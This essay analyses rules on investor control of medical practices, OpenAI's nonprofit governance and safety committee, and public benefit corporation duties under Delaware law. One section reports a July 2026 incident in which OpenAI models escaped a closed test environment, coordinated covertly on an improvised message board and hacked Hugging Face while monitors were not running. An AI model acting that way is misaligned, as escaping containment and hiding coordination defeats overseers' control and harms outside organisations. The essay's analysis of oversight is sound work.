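California's Senate Bill 351, in force since January 2026, covers private equity groups and hedge funds involved "in any manner" with a doctors' or dentists' practice, according to Cooley's *California's New Laws Targeting Nonclinical Influence on Healthcare* (2025). These investors may not interfere with professional judgment, for instance by deciding which tests a patient needs, or control hiring and firing, clinical staffing, billing, contracts with insurers or the choice of medical equipment. The law does not cover passive investors, hospitals or firms that only lend against a health-care facility's assets,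 as McDermott Will & Schulte explains.

SB 351 also bans two kinds of clause in these investors' management contracts, according to Foley & Lardner's *California SB 351 Signed*. One stops doctors who leave from competing with the practice, and the other stops doctors from criticising its quality of care or the investor's methods of raising revenue. These clauses are void, and enforcement falls mainly to the state's attorney general, according to Reed Smith's *California's new restrictions on private equity in health care*. Whether an investor may hold the power to replace the owner depends on the older ban on the corporate practice of medicine, and the fertility case may settle the question.

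### What has happened since

The first test of Oregon's law came within weeks of its start date. In February 2026 the nonprofit hospital system PeaceHealth said it would replace Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group that had staffed its emergency departments for 35 years, with Atlanta-based ApolloMD. Only a doctor-owned practice could provide the care, so a new company, Lane Emergency Physicians, would formally do so.

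According to Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), ApolloMD created Lane days after the announcement and gave it an address in Atlanta. Lane's sole owner was a doctor who appeared to live in Illinois and had been ApolloMD's "Medical Director of the Year". ApolloMD replied that Lane would make all the clinical decisions.

The local doctors sued, and federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of testimony and argument. He called the arrangement a "shell game" and said he believed ApolloMD's chief executive and Lane's owner had lied under oath, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth* (2026). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against private equity in health care, cites testimony in *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026) that ApolloMD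 and Lane had no written contracts with each other. It says the judge thought this had helped ApolloMD conceal its control.

PeaceHealth gave up the plan in May, before Judge Kasubhai ruled, and agreed to a new three-year contract with the local doctors. The parties' *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026) ended the case on 20 May. Kasubhai had said that his spoken findings were part of the record, but other courts have no judgment to follow on the law's limits.

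The law probably influenced PeaceHealth's decision, but it was not the only pressure. All 41 local doctors and physician assistants had refused to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days, and medical staff at the three hospitals had voted no confidence in PeaceHealth's leaders. A less popular group of doctors might not have won so quickly. ApolloMD's chief executive says the company does not interfere with how its doctors practise (Olgin, 2026, *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle*).

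California's attorney general has brought the state's main cases. In May 2026 Aspen Dental Management, which private equity firms own, agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026). The state had accused it of false advertising and of running dental practices it was only supposed to support. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures* (2026) reports that the allegations included breaches of SB 351.

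The Aspen settlement restricts more of the Rowan contracts than SB 351 does. It limits Aspen's rights to replace a practice's owner, Aspen's control of the practice's property, and fees that depend on revenue or profit. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and this one needed a court's approval. Saran, Scalzo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Recent California AG Settlement Is a Wake-Up Call* that some of the attorney general's positions may go beyond current law. They advise health-care businesses, which have an interest in a narrow reading of the law.

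### Should regulators supervise conduct or contracts?

If investors can control a practice without owning it, one could conclude that ownership rules fail and regulators should supervise conduct instead. An ownership ban may even make supervision harder, because it gives investors a reason to hide their involvement. Arizona's licensing scheme for law firms makes some of these investors visible to regulators, because it also covers management companies paid from a firm's revenue.

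The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, takes a milder position in the fertility case. It wants to keep the ban on corporate practice, but it told the appeal court that clauses for removing a practice's owner are common and that judges should not reject them all. It said judges should ask whether a particular deal has actually given the investor undue influence over care. The association warned that rigid rules would stifle innovation and disrupt many existing arrangements. Opponents of Oregon's law similarly told legislators that many practices need outside investment to survive. Rooke-Ley and colleagues, who support stricter rules, accept that some struggling practices can choose only between an MSO and a hospital chain.

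The opposite conclusion is that ownership rules can work if they also cover contracts. In the fertility case, the California attorney general argues that an investor with the right to replace the owner "effectively owns the practice" (*Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California's Ban*, 2026). He adds that an MSO has undue control if the owner cannot dismiss it without fear of losing the practice. Rooke-Ley and colleagues want states to ban agreements that restrict share transfers and to require a practice's owners to treat patients there. Rooke-Ley later represented the Eugene doctors in court, so he is also an advocate in this dispute.

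The fertility case supports the attorney general's view. It became public because the owner refused an order to dismiss two colleagues, lost his position and ended up in court. An owner who expected to be replaced for refusing might have complied, and a regulator looking for misconduct would have seen a doctor making an ordinary staffing decision. The power to replace the owner is easier to find, because it usually appears in a contract that regulators can read before anyone is harmed.

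The Oregon case shows the weakness of relying on contracts alone, because ApolloMD and Lane had not written any. The judge had to work out who was in control from testimony and ApolloMD's bid documents. He could do so because Oregon bans control in practice as well as particular contract clauses. Regulators probably need both kinds of rule, but it is too early to know whether Oregon's patients will receive better care.

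Even Oregon's law leaves Kestrel considerable influence over Rowan. It does not cap the management fee or stop Rowan Management from lending to the clinic to cover a shortfall. Rowan Management may also own the equipment, hold the lease and run the booking system, and Rowan could not stay open for long without them. Rules about who may hold shares do not limit influence gained through contracts, credit and supply. Any organisation that relies on one lender or supplier, including an AI developer that rents its computing power, has to consider what that company wants.

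## Has nonprofit control protected safety decisions at OpenAI?

Dr Moreno held every share in the Rowan clinic but could not overrule the company that managed it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has strong powers on paper, because it appoints the directors of the business. Those powers protect safety judgments only if the nonprofit's directors know what the business is doing and can enforce unpopular decisions.

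### From capped profits to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money. Investors could buy stakes, but a cap limited their profits, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary directly and had to put the mission before profit.

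In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so both had grounds to object. Delaware's attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general can therefore act for the people a dangerous model would put at risk.

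Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring, which OpenAI calls a recapitalisation, took effect on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the three versions:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
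|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board, directly | The PBC's board, without the nonprofit | A PBC board that the nonprofit appoints |
| What comes first | The mission | At best, a balance between mission and profit | The mission on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
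| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its safety and appointment powers |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up control of ordinary business decisions and received a much larger stake. By September 2026 that stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The stake will fund a great deal of charity, but it also gives the Foundation an investor's interests. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper.

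The warrant gives the Foundation extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the Foundation favour speed over caution. A two-month delay would hardly affect a 15-year target, so the warrant matters more if the Foundation ever has to consider a long halt.

### What the attorneys general secured

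OpenAI accepted much the same terms in both states. The California terms are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General's office (2025) signed with the nonprofit.

The Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. These powers last as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, which only the Foundation can decide to give up. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that carry votes on directors.

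Investors still have some power over the board. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a PBC director, although shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, removing a director the Foundation supports would take about nine tenths of the remaining votes. Investors could remove a director for being cautious, but they could not choose the replacement, and the Foundation could appoint another cautious director.

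The PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the whole company's safety practices in developing and releasing models. The SSC can require safety measures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

Suppose, again, that the staff testing a new model ask for two more months to understand something it did. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). If Altman decides to go ahead, the SSC can still stop him if someone has told it about the problem.

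Outsiders can't easily tell how far this power extends. The memorandum does not define "safety and security". A contract between the Foundation and the PBC gives the SSC a right to approve the PBC's actions on these matters, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. The California attorney general has a right to see the contract.

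The two boards have almost the same members. The terms required at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the PBC's board by October 2026. Nine of the 11 now sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published that month. If the Foundation voted on whether to dismiss the PBC's board, most of those voting would be deciding on their own dismissal.

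The overlap extends to the SSC, because only its chair is barred from the PBC's board. Bret Taylor, who now chairs both boards, was on the SSC when its current chair joined, according to OpenAI. The terms address divided loyalties mainly by requiring annual training, which the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide.

Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least annually. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or any loss of its power to appoint directors, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the plan. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected might have to go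 to court. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations, but no term specifically requires it to report a safety incident or a model that the SSC delayed.

The PBC must also follow the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

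### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The old structure gave the nonprofit more power than the new one does, but it still failed its best-known test. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

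People still dispute why the board dismissed its chief executive. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The two accounts are partly compatible, because part-time directors learn about a model's risks mainly from management and cannot judge safety well if they cannot trust the chief executive. But a board can lose trust in an executive without trying to stop a dangerous product.

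The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman without the investors' consent, but they could not make employees stay, and without them the company would have been worth very little. In the case about Halmer's law firm, the European judges worried that an investor might threaten to withdraw money. At OpenAI the threat came from employees, who said they would leave, and those who held equity stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The board would have faced the same threat if it had dismissed Altman purely to stop an unsafe release, so the outcome matters for safety whatever the motive was.

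Partners in a law firm can resist an investor's management company because they can leave and take their clients with them. At OpenAI, however, the staff's freedom to leave protected the chief executive against the nonprofit. Staff mobility therefore helps independent judgment only when the staff favor caution.

### What the safety committee has delayed

The best evidence that nonprofit control has affected a safety judgment comes from the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk co-founded. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". At other times, its requests for more data before a final review also caused delays. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used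 its authority.

This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a committee with no real power would not have delayed anything. But the passage does not give dates or reasons, or name the models. The delays may have lasted a few days or several months, and may have come before or after the 2025 restructuring. Kolter spoke under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work in a case about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the SSC, or the SSC may have asked only for delays that the managers were willing to accept.

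A disputed release, however, suggests that nonprofit control has not always protected safety decisions. In early 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release broke OpenAI's own safety commitments, which a new California law, SB 53, had made binding (Fortune, 2026). If the group is right, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) allowed a release that it could have stopped.

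### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain describes how many of the important decisions came earlier. From 12 May, AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages but did not understand what they meant. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

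OpenAI then took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The company has acknowledged that its monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these evaluations.

These decisions all concerned testing, while Kolter described only decisions about releases in court. The SSC's authority also covers model development, so it could probably have demanded better monitoring or a pause. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If the SSC knew about them, it did not do enough, and if it did not know, it could not use its power to intervene when it was needed. Similarly, an English regulator cannot punish an owner for ordering a lawyer to settle a case if nobody reports the order.

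The incident is weaker evidence that investors influenced a safety judgment. No public evidence shows that pressure for revenue led staff to continue the tests, and they may have misread what they saw. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Meta is an ordinary for-profit company. Since developers with very different structures had similar failures, nonprofit control is very unlikely to be the cause, but it was not enough to prevent the incident at OpenAI.

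OpenAI's written policies did not help much. In September 2026 the Preparedness Framework, which covers models used inside the company as well as outside it, was 17 months old and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. In May OpenAI had also published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this newer policy, but it applies largely to models in use outside the company. The rules with the clearest legal force therefore cover internal use least, and that is the stage at which the July failures happened.

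### Oversight after the incident

Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that the Foundation might lack the staff to oversee the PBC. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support them, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

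The Foundation could fix much of this itself. Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board has the final say, so a shortage of staff would reflect the board's own choices. But most of the board's members also run the PBC, so they would be requesting staff at the expense of the company they run.

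At the time of its restructuring, OpenAI described its structure as the "strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", a defence that does not answer the later criticisms. But after the July incident, the company said it would add safeguards, update the Preparedness Framework and slow some training in the meantime. It also asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Fortune (2026). *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began in November to let four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

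These changes may well make OpenAI safer, but they are weaker evidence that nonprofit control protects safety decisions, because a company with ordinary shareholders could make them too, and its managers could later reverse them. Stronger evidence would be that the SSC had insisted on any of them, but OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation of the incident.

The most important change at the Foundation was the appointment of Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he later worked on AI testing for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation and a member of the SSC, but only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation,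 seven weeks before the deadline.

Christiano's appointment suggests that OpenAI's board is willing to face awkward questions about safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

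It is currently difficult to judge whether nonprofit control has protected safety decisions at OpenAI. The PBC's first annual report on its mission was due in late October 2026, and there was no sign of it by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what the SSC knew before the July incident and when it had delayed models. OpenAI could explain both without revealing how its models work.

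A stock market listing would test the structure further. OpenAI had confidentially filed for one by June 2026 but had not set a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The Foundation's appointment power should survive a listing unless the Foundation agrees to change it, and the attorneys general would hear of any such plan in advance. But a listed company's share price would react within minutes to news that the SSC had halted a major model, and employees who own shares would see how much money the decision had cost them.

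California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 15 November. He had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

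No court has yet ruled on these accusations. The case shows that the official who negotiated the safety terms was dissatisfied with OpenAI's safety practices a year later. It is not evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit status gave California more power over it, because a state can also sue an ordinary company for deception or public nuisance.

### Do mission guardians do too little?

The OpenAI Foundation is a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put a company's stated mission above its investors' returns. Many critics expect such guardians to give in to commercial pressure. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. She concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", largely because AI development costs so much that they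 must keep raising money.

Her explanation is persuasive, but her conclusion is too sweeping. The SSC's two formal delays seem to be counterexamples, unless they did OpenAI no harm. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that guardians at OpenAI have won small conflicts and lost the one large conflict that became public.

Some directors also have business interests that could conflict with safety decisions. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A director with a stake in a supplier could lose money if OpenAI slowed its training, even without owning OpenAI shares. D'Angelo was on the SSC when Kolter joined it. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI, and two directors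 who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. The terms require most PBC directors to be independent but let the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

None of this proves that a director ever put money before safety. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that when directors sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A director in that position might sincerely believe that the profitable choice also serves the mission.

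### Or too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also make reckless decisions that hurt both the investors and the mission, because they do not answer to investors and gain nothing personally from success. They know of only three companies that have given self-appointed guardians the power to override investors (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), and they count the first two as failures.

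When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and its chief executive later resigned. Unilever lost billions in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

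The directors did not get what they wanted either, because in 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The board nearly destroyed its investors' stakes, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

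Two cases are not enough to show how often guardians fail. If half of such arrangements broke down, two picked at random would both fail a quarter of the time. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without a public crisis, so one could say its arrangement usually worked. The damage is also uncertain, because many things affect the share price of a company as large as Unilever, and OpenAI's investors came close to a disaster but did not suffer one. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

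Fried and Reiter's use of the OpenAI case also depends on the board's disputed motive, because their argument requires directors who sacrificed profit for the mission. If the review is right that the board had lost trust in Altman, the episode looks more like a badly handled dismissal of a chief executive, which can happen at any company. The ice cream case would then be the only clear example. The argument that guardians do too little holds on either account, because the board had to give way whatever its reasons were.

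The two failures may support the opposite conclusion. Ben & Jerry's directors and OpenAI's board both had the right to decide, but Unilever overrode the directors, and OpenAI's board reversed its own decision when employees threatened to leave. The mission suffered partly because the guardians could not enforce their decisions. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to let a large majority of investors dismiss them, as Anthropic does. This would limit investors' losses from a reckless decision, but it would also let them undo a sound decision that cost a lot of money.

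Their argument is more convincing as a warning about how boards intervene, since both boards made a drastic decision without the support they needed to carry it out. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's restructuring did little to reduce this danger, because the Foundation still appoints every PBC director and can block anything that affects safety. But the SSC can now hold back a single model without dismissing anyone, and its two formal delays caused no revolt. It has not yet had to hold back OpenAI's most valuable model for six months, with a listing approaching and staff free to leave.

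## What does a public-benefit charter require of directors?

Many of the limits on OpenAI's investors come from terms that two attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI alone. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds much less. Delaware law lets a PBC's directors put safety ahead of profit but does not require them to, and it gives the public no right to sue over how they balance the two.

### The balancing duty

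The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders, or a reduction in a bad one.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. For an AI developer, those affected could include a hospital that criminals might attack with a new model. The law does not rank or weight the three interests, so a board could give the most weight to returns every year.

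The same section protects directors from shareholders who dislike the result. Directors meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares is a conflict of interest only if it would be one at an ordinary company. A director whose shares might lose $10 million in value if a model came out late could therefore still vote on the delay.

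If directors fail to balance the three interests but had no conflict of interest, the law does not treat the failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. This gives them some protection, because Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its public-benefit goals, its measures of progress, the relevant facts and its own assessment. The board chooses the goals and the measures, so a developer could measure public benefit by how many people use its models and report record progress even if it had cut its safety testing in half. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. OpenAI must report to the public every year only because the attorneys general insisted on it.

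### Who can sue

Under section 367, only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, 2% of the company was worth about $10 billion. If it lists on the stock market, an investor with $2 million in shares could sue, such as a fund that thinks safety delays cost too much or a campaigner who thinks the board ignores safety. Either would still have to overcome the directors' protection and meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf.

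People outside the company cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365, directors do not owe that duty to the people it is supposed to benefit or to those the company's conduct affects. If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for giving its patients too little weight. Patients depend on shareholders to enforce the balance, even though shareholders often gain when directors neglect patients.

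### The first major ruling

Courts had said almost nothing about these duties until July 2026, when Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Glover and Korn (2026) describe the dispute in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students at American universities, was about to breach a loan condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two funds had lent it about $109 million and owned 25.5% of its shares. They offered new money in return for the option to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Using the whole option would give the funds about 85% of the company.

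A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and then approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had demanded a vote, and both the chief executive and the company's lawyers had recommended one, but the company never held it. Shareholders with about 30% of the company sued the committee.

The judge dismissed the case. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. The judge held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance. He also found that section 365 protected the committee. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) reports that the shareholders accepted that the directors were independent and challenged only the search for other offers. They did not properly challenge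 how the committee had weighed the interests of students or the company's mission.

This could matter a lot if someone wanted to buy an AI developer. Suppose one bidder offers $500 billion and plans to close the safety team, while another offers $450 billion and would keep it. Directors of an ordinary company that had decided to sell would have to pursue the higher price, but a PBC's directors could accept the lower bid to keep the safety team.

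The MPower case suggests that the law protects directors who favour investors as well as those who favour the mission. There, the law protected directors who let two lenders take control of the company even though most shareholders objected. The directors may have had good reasons, since the company urgently needed cash.

Glover and Korn warn against reading too much into the ruling, because the judge decided it on the complaint alone, before trial, and the shareholders had conceded several important points. The judge also left open whether a court should ask if directors balanced the interests reasonably when they sell control. The law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The ruling strongly supports directors'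 power to balance those interests, but shareholders will find it hard to enforce the duty to do so.

### A six-month delay under three duties

Suppose a developer's testers cannot explain some of a new model's behaviour and ask for six more months. The delay would cost $5 billion in revenue. For simplicity, assume shareholders would lose all of it. The testers think an immediate release carries a 1% risk of a cyberattack that would cost the company $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion, and that the delay would remove this risk.

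At an ordinary company, directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders. They may consider harm to outsiders only as far as it affects that value, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing $100 billion is worth $1 billion on average, so a delay costing $5 billion would leave shareholders $4 billion worse off. Shareholders would gain from the delay only if the risk were above 5%.

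If everyone else's losses are included, the delay is worth $10 billion and makes sense at any risk above 0.5%, ignoring what customers lose by waiting. At risks between 0.5% and 5%, the ordinary company's duty therefore favours release, although a delay would be better for society.

A PBC's directors must consider the people who might suffer from the attack, as well as the shareholders and the stated public benefit. They may decide that avoiding $9 billion of expected harm to others justifies a net loss of $4 billion to shareholders, or that it doesn't, and release the model. If they are well informed and have no conflict of interest, the law probably protects them either way.

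OpenAI's directors have a different duty in decisions about safety or security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's charter to direct them to "consider only the Mission", which is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", so they may not weigh either the $5 billion or the $100 billion as a loss to shareholders.

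Directors could still have reason not to delay. If the model would help researchers find new medicines, humanity might lose more from waiting six months than the $9 billion of expected harm. The $5 billion of revenue might also still count, because it would pay for a lot of safety research. The clause does not clearly forbid directors to count money as a means to the mission, much as an ordinary company may count safety as a means to profit.

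| | Ordinary company | PBC | OpenAI's PBC, on a safety issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors must weigh | Long-term value for shareholders | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the stated public benefit | The mission |
| They may weigh | Harm to outsiders, if it would cost the company money | The three interests in any proportion a sensible person could approve | The benefits of an early release to humanity and, arguably, revenue that would support the mission |
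| They may not | Sacrifice shareholders' value purely to protect outsiders | Leave out any of the three interests | Weigh shareholders' returns for their own sake |
| The delay, at a 1% risk | Hard to justify on these figures | Permitted, but so is release | Required only if it serves the mission better than release |

In practice, ordinary directors have more freedom than the table suggests. Courts rarely overrule an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A board could also say that it feared a risk above 5% or lasting damage to the company's reputation. Greco and Guarnera describe the protection for PBC directors as a statutory version of the rule that courts already apply to ordinary directors.

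### What OpenAI's clause covers

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the directors of a public benefit corporation would not have to put the mission first unless the charter changed their duty. OpenAI's charter does change it, but only for "safety and security issues". These include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed their full scope.

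The board could therefore treat the six-month delay as a question of product quality, and it would then weigh the shareholders' $5 billion again. The same uncertainty affects how much computing power the company reserves for safety tests. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and it regrets that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying. A company could spend heavily to defeat a safety law while its directors weighed the savings for shareholders.

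Another difficulty is that the mission no longer contains the word "safely". Fortune (2026) quotes a critic, Ebrahim, who says that without an explicit reference to safety "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". That may be too pessimistic, because a catastrophe would not benefit humanity, and the OpenAI Charter refers to "safe and beneficial AGI". Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, describes the nonprofit's purpose as a "public safety mission", so Delaware's attorney general would probably interpret the mission as including safety. But a director who sincerely thought that speed helped humanity most could vote for an early release without breaking the mission clause.

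OpenAI's clause resembles a lawyer's duty under Model Rule 5.4, because both are meant to keep investors' returns out of a judgment that affects other people. The clause is stricter in one respect, since it bars directors from approving a risky release in order to enrich shareholders, while a law firm may turn down an injury claim because it would not pay.

The lawyer's rule is easier to enforce, however, because it limits who may hold power over the lawyer, while OpenAI's clause limits the reasons that directors may consider. A regulator can check a law firm's share register for outsiders but can't look up a director's reasons in the same way. OpenAI's investors also keep their shares and some power to remove directors. Minutes may help, and Glover and Korn advise PBC boards to record how they considered each interest. But good lawyers can help a board produce careful minutes whatever its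 real reasons were.

A lawyer also has a client who can ask questions, get a second opinion or complain to a body that can disbar the lawyer. But OpenAI's directors serve all of humanity, which must rely on the nonprofit and the attorneys general to object on its behalf.

### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, for about 13 months. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, reports that xAI began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation in April. Its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. It quietly gave up the status in May 2024.

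By late 2024, Musk and xAI were suing OpenAI in a complaint in which their lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, listed xAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation" months after it had stopped being one. xAI was still making this claim in court in May 2025, before the change became widely known, so outsiders who relied on the label would have been wrong for a year.

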